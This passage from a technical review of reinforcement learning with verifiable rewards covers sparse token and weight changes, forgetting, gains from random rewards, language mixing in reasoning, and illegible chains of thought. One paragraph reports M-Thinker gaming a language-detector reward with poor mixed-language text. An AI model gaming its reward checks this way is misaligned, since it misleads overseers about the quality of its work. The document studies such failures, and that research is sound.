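Most of these runs were also short, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. In a DAPO run followed to step 200, divergence rose throughout and became more concentrated in a small set of tokens. Qwen3-8B showed the same sparse pattern after nearly twice as many steps. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with the KL coefficient at zero and found that, late in training, over 99 per cent of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 after an update. This is the change from a single update, and many small updates in the same direction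 can add up.

### A few tokens carry most of the gain

To test whether the few changed tokens matter, Meng and colleagues had one model write a response but drew the next token from the other model wherever the two diverged beyond a threshold. The table shows results for AIME 2024. The counts exclude positions where the other model picked the same token.

| Model writing the response | Source of inserted tokens | Accuracy without insertions | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy with insertions |
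|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 8.2% | 38 (3.9%) | Above 25% |
| Base | DAPO | 8.2% | 280 (7.8%) | Above 44% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 25.5% | 29 (5.0%) | Below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 44.8% | 173 (10.1%) | Below 8.5% |

Replacing a few dozen tokens was enough to raise the base model's accuracy to the SimpleRL model's, or to undo that gain. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replaced tokens grew, so no single token was responsible. The base model's substitutes usually looked reasonable to a human reader, and many meant much the same as the tokens they replaced.

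The result follows partly from the method. A mixture that follows the trained model wherever the two models disagree will behave much like the trained model, so the recovered accuracy is less surprising than how few tokens it took. The procedure also has to run the trained model at every position to determine where to use its choice instead of the base model's. The base model could continue from the right choices but could not find them by itself.

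Mixing tokens from two models may also lower accuracy in itself. On AIME 2025, the base model scored 5.3 per cent, but the SimpleRL model with base tokens inserted scored below 4 per cent. Inserting 13 SimpleRL tokens raised the base model's score above 14 per cent, slightly past the SimpleRL model's 12.7. Gaps this small on 30 problems may be noise.

### How small changes compound over a long response

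Suppose the trained model and the base model sample with the same random draws, and at each token there is a 1 per cent chance that they pick different tokens. The chance that they produce the same 1,000-token response is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. On average, they first differ after about 100 tokens, and from then on they are continuing different texts.

Two responses from the same model also differ, so different text doesn't prove that the policy has changed. The same 1 per cent switching rate can correspond to very different amounts of KL divergence. If training moves an even choice between two tokens to 51–49, the divergence is about 0.0002 at that token, or 0.2 over 1,000 such tokens, and a reader would have trouble telling which model wrote a given response. If training instead raises an unlikely token from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent at each position, the divergence is about 0.0065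 per token, or 6.5 over 1,000 tokens. A typical response from the trained model is then several hundred times as likely under that model as under the base.

Changes concentrated in a few tokens can be small overall and still greatly raise accuracy. Suppose 990 tokens in a 1,000-token response keep the same probabilities, and at each of the other ten only one choice leads to a correct answer. If the base model makes the right choice 70 per cent of the time and the trained model 95 per cent, the base model gets all ten right in 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8 per cent, of its attempts, and the trained model in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

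Each fork adds about 0.2 to the KL divergence, so the total is 2.0, or 0.002 per token. A KL penalty would hardly have prevented this. Even with β at 0.04, the strongest value in the recipes above, a penalty on the whole response would subtract 0.08 from the objective, while the gain in accuracy adds 0.57.

The few tokens that training promotes from a very low base probability add much more. Suppose a DAPO response has 200 highly divergent positions, and at 5 per cent of them, or ten, the trained model chose a token with a base probability under 1 per cent. If the trained model gives each of these tokens a probability of at least 50 per cent, these ten alone make the response at least 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, times as likely under the trained model as under the base. The base model would not produce this response in a realistic number of samples, although more than 80 per cent of the response's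 tokens have almost the same probabilities under both models.

Mistral remarks that the policy diverges substantially, while Meng and colleagues find that most predictions barely move, but they are describing the same kind of model at different scales. Mistral gives no figure for the divergence, so it is unclear how much of it was needed to solve the problems and how much was drift in style.

### Distance and direction in weight space

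Meng and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved by adding up the absolute changes and dividing by the combined size of the weights before and after training. For Qwen2.5-32B, the ratio was 0.00143 after reinforcement learning and 0.00347 after supervised fine-tuning with the same amount of data and number of steps. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was 0.00136 after reinforcement learning and 0.00944 after supervised fine-tuning. A ratio of 0.00143 means the changes add up to about 0.3 per cent of the total size of the weights.

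*Magistral* examines how the weights of a 24-billion-parameter model changed during training with reinforcement learning alone and no KL term. Mistral saved checkpoints during the run and analyzed them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. It kept the top two directions and moved the final weights by various amounts along them. It then had each altered model write 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, and plotted the answers' reward and length.

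Moving the weights along one direction made responses longer and raised reward, until responses ran into the length penalty and the hard limit. For models averaging between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens per response, reward grew in proportion to the logarithm of length. Much of the change along this path was therefore in how long the model reasons. The starting model could already reason at length somewhat, so training may have needed mainly to strengthen an existing tendency.

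Mistral concludes that reinforcement learning moves the weights in a low-dimensional space. The plot is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a long random walk in a very high-dimensional space also has about three quarters of its variance in its top two principal components. The length direction is better supported, because Mistral tested it by generating text.

Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning concentrates its updates in small subnetworks, while supervised fine-tuning changes weights broadly. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores only about two to three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so a step of 0.000001, the learning rate DAPO used, rounds to no change. When they repeated the training in 32-bit precision, the sparsity disappeared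 and performance was identical.

They also found that the weight changes had full rank under every algorithm they tried, so no small set of patterns accounts for the change within a layer. This doesn't contradict Mistral's result, because a single direction through the whole weight space can alter every matrix in the model, and each matrix's change can have full rank. So the evidence that reinforcement learning makes sparse changes is stronger for next-token predictions than for weights.

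### Skills outside the rewarded tasks

If most predictions don't change, abilities that the reward ignores should mostly survive. Mistral found that they did in Magistral Medium. It trained the model on text only, but the score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images, rose by 5 points to 70 per cent, and the score on a harder version that puts the question inside the image rose by 12 points to 52.1. Mistral reports no regression on most of the image benchmarks. Function calling went from 87.2 to 87.4 and instruction following from 86.8 to 87.4, which are best read as no change.

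Skills also carried over between the rewarded domains. A 24-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics went from 22.7 to 38.3 per cent on LiveCodeBench, and one trained only on code went from 32.2 to 49.7 per cent on AIME 2024. Both gains probably come from longer reasoning, which helps on any problem that needs care. They are weaker evidence about skills that don't benefit from longer reasoning, and they don't measure how many different questions a model can solve given many attempts, a number that often shrank in the comparisons above.

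Shenfeld and colleagues tested forgetting more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. GRPO used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared models that had reached the same score on the new task. Scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly the same after GRPO but fell after supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

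They attribute GRPO's low forgetting to on-policy sampling, which keeps training among responses the model already gives. GRPO also learns from wrong answers, which was another possible cause, so they tested a version that reinforced only correct samples. Forgetting was about as low as with GRPO. With a method that learned from right and wrong answers written by others, forgetting was about as high as with supervised fine-tuning.

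Two of their further tests suggest that a model keeps old skills by staying close to the base model's behaviour, not through reinforcement learning itself. They trained a model by ordinary imitation on text from a model that had gone through reinforcement learning, and it forgot no more than that model had. In the small classifier, they could also calculate the perfectly accurate set of answers closest to the base model, and a model that imitated those answers forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. The link between KL and forgetting was weaker in language models than in the classifier, with KL accounting for 71 per cent of the variation, and the largest language model they tested had 3 billion parameters.

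Their theorem makes a stronger claim, that under certain conditions policy gradient training converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting one in KL. Müller and Cayci proved the same limit for the natural gradient. In the example of clean English and mixed languages, the ordinary gradient misses that limit and heads toward always writing clean English. That policy has a KL divergence of 1.61 from the base, against 1.56 for the closest perfect policy. The two divergences are nearly equal, but the clean-English policy has lost the rarer style altogether, so a policy can stay about as close to its base as the theorem predicts and still lose most of its variety.

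### Gains from random rewards

Accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model has learned from its reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. The conference version reports that accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards, so the model could get nearly three quarters of the improvement without any information about which answers were right.

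Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which they argue can strengthen habits that were already likely after pretraining. This could happen because, with a bound of 0.2, the clip never limits the rise of a token already at 90 per cent probability, but stops downward pressure once the token falls to 72 per cent. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so over repeated updates the downward pushes can stop taking effect before the upward ones. With a single update per batch, clipping has no effect, so this account would predict no gain.

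Later work questions both the size of the gain and its cause. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the accuracy figures in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and argue that they don't match. A starting score that is too low would inflate the gain from any kind of training.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. It also notes that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math had acknowledged possible contamination from similar problems in the training and validation sets of MATH. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that random rewards lead Qwen2.5 models to retrieve memorised answers. If so, the effect would be specific to particular models and benchmarks.

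Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on arithmetic problems that they generated themselves. They used two saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on more curated, task-focused text. Both learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates each. When the earlier checkpoint had written the responses, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the later checkpoint had written them, the earlier one gained 2.9 and the later one 13.7. The difference between the checkpoints' gains on the same responses therefore came from the model being trained.

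The instructions in the prompt also affected accuracy. Another checkpoint, which started at 20.5 per cent, was trained with random rewards and with strings of random tokens in place of the questions. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5 per cent on real problems. With random tokens alone, accuracy never rose above 23 per cent.

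The best runs make this look more reliable than it is. In the stored-response experiment, one run took the later checkpoint from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent, but the average gain over the same 16 runs was 4.5 points. Picking out the best run requires the correct answers, which the reward did not use. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys analyses predicting that a reward unrelated to correctness will make a policy drift without learning, and the averages fit that prediction. Some of that drift happens to lead to much better answers, and how often it does depends on the starting model.

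## Language mixing in the reasoning of reward-trained models

Several developers found that models trained with verifiable rewards began switching between human languages within a single chain of thought, which researchers call language mixing or code-switching. The earlier example of clean English and mixed solutions assumed that both styles earn the same reward. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of real models, and the answer affects what a KL penalty could do about mixing.

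### Defining and measuring language mixing

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example in which a model is asked in English how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model works out in English that the least common multiple is 60, switches to Chinese to look for multiples of 60 and finds that 120 is too large, then returns to English and answers that there is only one. A reader who knows both languages can follow every step.

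To measure mixing, they identify the language of each line in a chain of thought with fastText, a small text classifier, and compute the entropy of each language's share of the lines. The entropy is zero when all the reasoning is in one language, and about 1.03 (using natural logarithms) when 50 per cent of the lines are in English, 30 per cent in Chinese and 20 per cent in French.

This measure has limitations. The classifier is often unreliable on lines that mix languages, and lines it classifies with a confidence below 0.5 count as unknown. A model that reasons entirely in English about a French question scores zero. Because the calculation first averages the language shares over the whole dataset, a model that wrote half its chains of thought in English and half in Chinese would score 0.69 without mixing languages in any of them.

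Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, count switches between Chinese characters and English words. They first remove formulas, digits, single letters and function names such as "sin", which look the same in Chinese and English mathematics. This method detects even single-word switches, so a long Chinese answer with one English term counts as mixed. The share of mixed responses can therefore be high even when nearly all the text is in one language.

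### What developers saw

DeepSeek reported language mixing in R1-Zero. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek suggests that the cause may be the pretraining data of DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is mostly Chinese and English. It does not test this explanation with a model pretrained on a different mix of languages.

In preliminary runs for *Magistral*, Mistral also found that models trained without language constraints often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. It describes these outputs as coherent but undesirable for users. Xiaomi reports mixing in *MiMo* (2025) as well, after applying reinforcement learning to MiMo-7B-Base, a purely pretrained model with 7 billion parameters.

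### Rewards for staying in one language

DeepSeek tested a language consistency reward on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model already fine-tuned on reasoning examples, over about 5,000 training steps. Language consistency fell gradually without the reward and stayed stable with it. Accuracy on AIME was comparable in the two runs, and accuracy on LiveCodeBench was slightly lower with the reward.

Later papers often cite DeepSeek for the claim that suppressing language mixing hurts accuracy. DeepSeek's ablation supports only a weak version of that claim, since the loss was slight, appeared only in coding, and could be ordinary variation between two runs. Language consistency also fell only modestly without the reward. DeepSeek plots the score on a scale from 0.86 to 1.00, so the model still mostly kept to one language.

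Mistral translated 10 per cent of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian, and added a reward for keeping to one language. To score a response, it removed mathematical notation and code, then ran a fastText classifier separately on the problem, the chain of thought and the answer. If all three were in the same language, the response earned an extra 0.1. A correct, well-formatted answer already earned 1.0, so responses that kept to the problem's language scored higher than correct answers they would otherwise have tied with.

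Mistral says that these changes left minimal language mixing and maintained performance on reasoning tasks, and that the model could also reason in languages outside the translated set. On AIME 2024, Magistral Medium scored 73.6 per cent in English, between 65.0 and 69.3 per cent in the five translated European languages, and 63.7 per cent in Chinese. Mistral suggests that forcing the model to reason in the question's language may explain the lower scores in other languages, but the starting model's scores fell by about as much on translated questions. Measuring the effect of this constraint would require testing a version of Magistral that could choose its own language.

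Xiaomi added a penalty for language mixing but found it hard to design. Chinese characters in an English response are easy to detect, but unwanted English words in a Chinese response are not, because formulas and code contain English words anyway. The penalty did not fully remove mixing, and it risked encouraging the model to answer in English regardless of the question's language.

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a similar failure in M-Thinker, a model from *Think Natively* (2025). M-Thinker received a reward when a detector found the question's language in its response. A stronger judge model gave it another reward for reasoning that agreed with reasoning in English. M-Thinker often produced poor text with just enough of the target language to satisfy the detector, mixed with many Chinese and English words. A classifier that labels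 a whole chain of thought at once, like Mistral's, could miss scattered foreign words like these.

### Which stage of training introduces mixing

Li and colleagues used English and Chinese versions of every MATH500 problem to compare models from successive stages of training. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The table shows their results for Chinese questions. The QwQ models come from Alibaba's Qwen team.

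| Model | Training | Responses that mix | Switches per response | Text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining only | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
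| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | RLVR from DeepSeek-V3-Base | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| R1 | Fine-tuning, then RLVR with a language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR is the training stage that triggers language mixing. The Qwen models fit this well. Pretraining leaves some mixing, fine-tuning on mostly single-language examples reduces it, and after RLVR, QwQ-32B-Preview mixes languages in 77.4 per cent of its responses. The later QwQ-32B mixes much less often, perhaps because its developers added a language constraint.

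The DeepSeek models fit this pattern less well. R1-Zero mixed languages less often than DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it started from, and less often than R1, even though R1's training rewarded consistency. Li and colleagues discount the figure for DeepSeek-V3-Base because the model tends to ramble after its answer, and they suggest that greedy decoding may explain the low figure for R1-Zero. Training samples tokens by probability, so it can produce switches that greedy decoding never shows. Li and colleagues call their claim about RLVR preliminary because the reasoning models also went through other kinds of training.

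Almost all of the measured mixing was English inside Chinese responses. On English questions, only DeepSeek-V3-Base mixed languages in more than 0.6 per cent of responses.

To see how mixing grows within a single run, they examined checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1, which another team had trained with GRPO from the fine-tuned model R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On English questions, the share of mixed responses rose from 25 per cent at the start to 73 per cent at step 800 and 100 per cent by step 1,800. Up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher than single-language ones, so GRPO would have reinforced them. Mixed responses averaged 0.44 at the start and 0.68 at step 800, compared with 0.28 and 0.44 for single-language responses.

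This is the most direct evidence that mixing can earn reward during training, but the sample is small. The published shares and averages are consistent with 64 responses per checkpoint. At step 1,200 the order reversed, and mixed responses averaged 0.56 against 0.61 for the rest, but only nine responses were still in one language. The starting level of mixing is also surprising, because two larger distilled models from the same family never mixed languages on English MATH500 questions in the stage comparison. This run may therefore not be typical.

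### Whether mixing improves answers

Li and colleagues tested the effect of mixing on QwQ-32B-Preview by blocking all English words while it answered Chinese questions. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 problems (p = 0.0017). They acknowledge that blocking tokens may itself lower accuracy. But on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, the model did better when it had to reason in Chinese.

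They then trained a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether a switch would help. To label the training examples, they blocked or forced a switch at one position and compared the final answers. On the entrance examination problems, about 14 per cent of the 2,670 labelled switches turned a wrong answer into a right one, 10 per cent did the reverse, and 76 per cent changed nothing. While the model writes, the probe blocks switches it predicts will hurt and forces those it predicts will help.

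Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and by 2.92 points on the entrance examination problems, averaged over five random splits of the data. Each split tested only about 24 of the 118 entrance examination problems, so the gain on that set is less than one problem per split. The probe's score for correctly blocking or forcing switches on that set was also indistinguishable from zero. These gains are weak evidence that better-chosen switches could help a model, and they provide little evidence on whether the switches it already makes are useful.

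Wang and colleagues restricted the writing systems that three distilled R1 models could use when reasoning about logic puzzles. On Hindi questions, forcing the models to reason in Latin script raised accuracy by 44 to 115 per cent in relative terms. Latin or Chinese script also improved accuracy on Arabic and Japanese questions, and the question's own script gave the lowest accuracy. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one. This suggests that the models benefit from reasoning in a language they handle well, not from alternating between languages.

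Reasoning in the question's own script did about as well as unrestricted reasoning for English, French and Chinese questions. The Chinese result conflicts with the drop in performance Li and colleagues found on MATH500, but the models and tasks were different.

Deliberately designed language mixing can help. Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, fine-tuned two models on examples that reasoned mainly in English but kept important Korean terms and quotations. Mixed reasoning scored highest in five of six comparisons with reasoning entirely in English or entirely in Korean. On translated competition mathematics, the smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, scored 55.8 per cent with mixed reasoning, 48.1 with English and 25.6 with Korean. This was supervised training on filtered examples, so it doesn't show that mixing produced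 by reward works as well.

The measured benefit is smaller for mixing that nobody designed. *x1* (2026), which studies a model that can choose its reasoning language, examined responses where the model had not explicitly changed language. On MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, the net benefit was 0.26 per cent where mixing had increased and 0.21 per cent where it had decreased. A difference that small would not matter to a user, but training could still reinforce it over thousands of steps.

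### Difficulty and the model's internal processing

Wang and colleagues also measured when models mix languages, using logic puzzles in six languages and multiple-choice questions in 15. The models mostly reasoned in the question's language when it was English or Chinese. With Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese questions, they mixed in English, Chinese or both. Final answers usually stayed in the question's language.

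Mixing also increased with difficulty. For R1-Distill-Llama-70B, average entropy was 0.11 on elementary, 0.32 on high school and 0.39 on college mathematics. Harder problems lead to longer reasoning, which gives more chances to switch. Length alone does not explain the increase, though, because Li and colleagues found that switches per token also rose slightly as responses got longer.

The distilled R1 models mixed languages more than the models they started from. Average entropy on the logic puzzles rose from 0.07 to 0.23 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 0.17 to 0.26 for Qwen2.5-32B. A model can therefore pick up mixing by imitation, without reinforcement learning of its own.

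Wang and colleagues looked for an internal cause using the logit lens, which shows the token a model would predict if its processing stopped at an intermediate layer. When R1-Distill-Llama-70B received Hindi questions, Latin-script tokens dominated the intermediate layers, and Hindi script appeared only in the last ones. As puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both in the intermediate layers and in the written reasoning. Across three models, the correlation between how common Latin script was in the intermediate layers and in the written reasoning was 0.72 to 0.92.

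Wang and colleagues conclude that mixing reflects an internal preference for certain scripts. However, the correlation covers only a few difficulty levels, and any two quantities that rise with difficulty will correlate. The finding about the intermediate layers does not depend on the correlation, and it is consistent with a model that learned mostly from English text. They did not trace mixing to pretraining or reinforcement learning, or test R1-Zero.

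### Reward can also push a model into one language

A correctness reward does not always increase language mixing. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and no language constraint. In the first pass through the training data, 47.18 per cent of the model's output was in English and 42.17 per cent in Chinese. By the second pass, 82.70 per cent was in English, and English stayed dominant afterwards, although some terms from the question's language remained.

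*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) calls this shift cross-lingual collapse. Its experiments used GRPO to train small, already fine-tuned models on GSM8K problems translated into one language at a time, and measured how many words of the reasoning were in that language. The table shows results for Ukrainian and Thai before and after training.

| Starting model | Question language | Accuracy | Words in question language |
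|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | Ukrainian | 7.4 → 45.2% | 75.8 → 0.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | Thai | 2.5 → 29.7% | 81.7 → 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian | 53.8 → 70.9% | 82.9 → 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Thai | 58.3 → 74.6% | 94.2 → 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8 → 39.7% | 98.8 → 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Thai | 36.6 → 68.3% | 87.2 → 8.3% |

OLMo-2, whose pretraining was mostly English, also switched to English for the Chinese, Korean and Japanese versions of GSM8K, while the two more multilingual models mostly kept those languages. The starting model therefore strongly affects which languages a model keeps using after training, but the effect is hard to predict. Llama stopped reasoning in Ukrainian but kept Thai, and Qwen did the reverse. Llama also gained almost as much accuracy in Thai as in Ukrainian, so a large gain does not require a change of language.

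The paper attributes the shift to a feedback loop. During sampling, the model sometimes continues in English, and those attempts succeed more often. GRPO reinforces them, so the next samples contain more English. Harder problems strengthen the effect. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, 94.0 per cent of Qwen's words on the test set were still Korean, compared with 14.5 per cent when the training data also included harder problems. In the Ukrainian run with Llama, adding a language consistency reward almost completely prevented the shift but modestly reduced accuracy. Without its language reward, M-Thinker answered every question in English, and its accuracy rose.

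*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows the same process in a purpose-built setting. Supervised fine-tuning first taught a model behaviours that depended on the language of its reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only correct final answers on one set of prompts for 200 steps. The model shifted to reasoning in Chinese because that earned more reward on those prompts. It also reasoned in Chinese on a second set of prompts, which reinforcement learning never used. Fine-tuning had taught it to refuse those prompts when it reasoned in Chinese, so its performance on them collapsed.

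### Three explanations

These results suggest that language mixing may earn reward, may be drift that the reward neither encourages nor prevents, or may be a behavior that pretraining had already made possible. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) says that the mechanisms behind code-switching in language models remain poorly understood.

The reward explanation has the best experimental support when one language works better than another. Hindi questions, the Ukrainian run with Llama and the planted Chinese behaviour all fit it. But this kind of advantage tends to move a model into the stronger language, and mixing stops once the model reasons entirely in that language. The evidence that lasting alternation between languages earns reward comes mostly from the Tina checkpoints and the MATH500 test with English blocked. DeepSeek's ablation is evidence against this in mathematics, where keeping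 the model to one language did not noticeably reduce performance.

The drift explanation fits that ablation better, since it predicts that a language reward can suppress mixing without lowering accuracy. But chance alone should rarely make mixing common. If two styles succeed equally often and one starts at 5 per cent, drift leaves its expected share at 5 per cent, so the rare style disappears in most runs and takes over in about one in 20. The ordinary gradient's bias toward common responses makes a takeover even less likely. DeepSeek, Mistral and Xiaomi all saw mixing, however. Reporting bias may contribute, since developers who saw none had less reason to report it, but a systematic cause seems more likely. For example, training that makes reasoning longer or more exploratory could also make language switches more common, because the same weights affect both.

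The habit explanation explains where the mixing comes from. Qwen2.5-32B already mixed languages in 14.8 per cent of its Chinese responses before any fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning started with mixed samples. The explanation also predicts that models mix languages that were common in pretraining, which fits DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero. It does not explain why QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages five times as often as the pretrained model. Mixing may begin as a habit from pretraining, with reward or drift determining whether it becomes more frequent.

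### What a KL penalty would do in each case

If mixing languages increases reward, a KL penalty should limit it without preventing it. Suppose mixed attempts succeed 45 per cent of the time and single-language attempts 40 per cent, and training changes how often the model mixes but not these success rates. The optimal policy then multiplies the starting odds of mixing by exp(0.05/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β at 0.04, odds of 1 to 20 become about 1 to 6. With β at 0.001, the model almost always mixes.

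If language mixing is drift that the reward does not favor, a KL penalty toward a fixed base model should pull the policy back, though only very weakly at β = 0.001, as in the earlier drift example. The pull would be even weaker if the reference model were updated during training.

If mixing is a pretrained habit, a KL penalty toward a purely pretrained model would tend to keep mixing at that model's rate, while a penalty toward an instruction-tuned model would push it lower. We can roughly estimate how much mixing adds to the KL divergence from figures reported by Li and colleagues. If switches occur at random at a steady rate, raising the average from a to b switches per response adds b · log(b/a) − b + a. Going from Qwen2.5-32B's 1.98 switches to QwQ-32B-Preview's 7.22 adds about 4.1, while starting from the instruction-tuned model's 0.36 adds about 14.8.

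If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.04, a penalty on the whole response would subtract about 0.16 for language mixing with the pretrained model as reference and 0.59 with the instruction-tuned one. With β at 0.001, it would subtract about 0.004 and 0.015, so a 1.5-point gain in accuracy from mixing would offset the penalty in either case. These figures are only rough, because real switches come in clusters and responses differ in length. They suggest that a penalty as weak as R1-Zero's would barely discourage mixing, whichever model it used as reference.

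Nobody appears to have varied the KL coefficient β while measuring how much a model mixes languages. DeepSeek's ablation varied the language reward instead. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* comes closest, reporting that removing the KL penalty and the reference resets lowers accuracy, but this result does not cover mixing. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* used slightly modified settings from SimpleRL-Zoo, which keeps a KL penalty. If the modifications left the penalty in place, those models switched away from the question's language despite it.

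R1-Zero mixed languages even though it was trained with a small KL penalty. But its reference model was updated during training, so this result is little evidence about how a stronger penalty toward a fixed model would affect mixing. Mistral controlled mixing without a KL penalty, so a penalty isn't necessary to prevent it.

To test whether language mixing grows because it earns reward, and whether the KL penalty limits it, researchers could train one purely pretrained model with the penalty's coefficient β set to 0, 0.001 and 0.04. They would use a fixed reference model and several random seeds for each value, then repeat the runs with an instruction-tuned model as the reference. In each run, they would count language switches in sampled responses and compare the success of mixed and single-language responses to the same question.

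## Loss of readability in reward-trained reasoning

A chain of thought can be hard to read even when it stays in one language. DeepSeek reported both poor readability and language mixing in R1-Zero, and researchers have since described at least five kinds of text with words like "unreadable" and "illegible". Each kind may have a different cause, so it matters which one a report describes.

### Kinds of unreadable text

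Untidy text is rambling or badly formatted, but a patient reader can follow it. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a GRPO-trained model repeatedly guesses at an intermediate value in an AIME problem before finding that it cancels out.

Odd vocabulary means invented words, or ordinary words in unusual senses. *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, a project from the SPAR research programme, lists "vantage", "marinade" and "watchers" as examples from OpenAI's o3. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) give a milder example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", meaning that only owners can merge.

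Shorthand replaces sentences with symbols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a note that GPT-6 Astra kept while playing a puzzle game: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for the colours of moving parts, so a reader who knows the game can decode the note.

Repetition is text that loops without adding anything, and gibberish is text with no meaning that a reader can recover. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a sample of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by the testing organisation METR. In the sample, fragments such as "Ear illusions" appear just before the model turns to its final code.

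Researchers also measure readability in different ways, and these measures can disagree. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) describes studies that ask people to check the reasoning, studies that use an AI judge, and one that tests how well a weak model can reject bad answers. An untidy chain of thought should pass a judge that looks only for meaningless text, while a weak model may fail to follow a clear argument because the mathematics is too hard for it. The SPAR project's judge gives one score from 0 to 100 for English, grammar, word choice, ease of reading and length together, so a low score doesn't show which of these caused it.

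### R1-Zero and the cold start

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's responses were often unsuitable for reading because they mixed languages or lacked formatting to highlight key points. It also lists endless repetition among the model's problems. Most of R1-Zero's documented faults are of these kinds rather than gibberish.

For R1, DeepSeek added a cold start, its name for fine-tuning the model on example chains of thought before reinforcement learning. It filtered out responses that were hard to read, and each example ended with a summary for the user. This fine-tuning makes readable solutions more common before reinforcement learning begins, and training that rewards readable and unreadable solutions equally then tends to keep or widen that lead.

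The KL penalty can't explain why R1's reasoning is more readable than R1-Zero's, because R1's first reinforcement learning stage used the same KL settings as R1-Zero. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cold start either, because R1 also had a reward for staying in one language and was trained further on general prompts.

### A study of illegible reasoning and its re-run

The most cited measurement of illegible reasoning comes from Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Jose tested R1 on 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and removed the multiple-choice options to make them harder. He sampled three responses to each question and had GPT-4o score how illegible the reasoning was. R1 averaged 4.30, and the paper reported that 29.4 per cent of its responses scored 7 or above. When Jose deleted the illegible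 parts of R1's reasoning and had the model continue from the rest, its accuracy fell considerably, which suggests that the model was using text that people couldn't follow.

The R1 scores did not replicate. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code using R1 hosted by Novita instead of Targon, the host Jose had used.

| Host | Average illegibility | Score 3 or above | Score 5 or above | Score 7 or above | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
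|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.31 | 79.3% | 34.9% | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (re-run) | 2.28 | 33% | 0.5% | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

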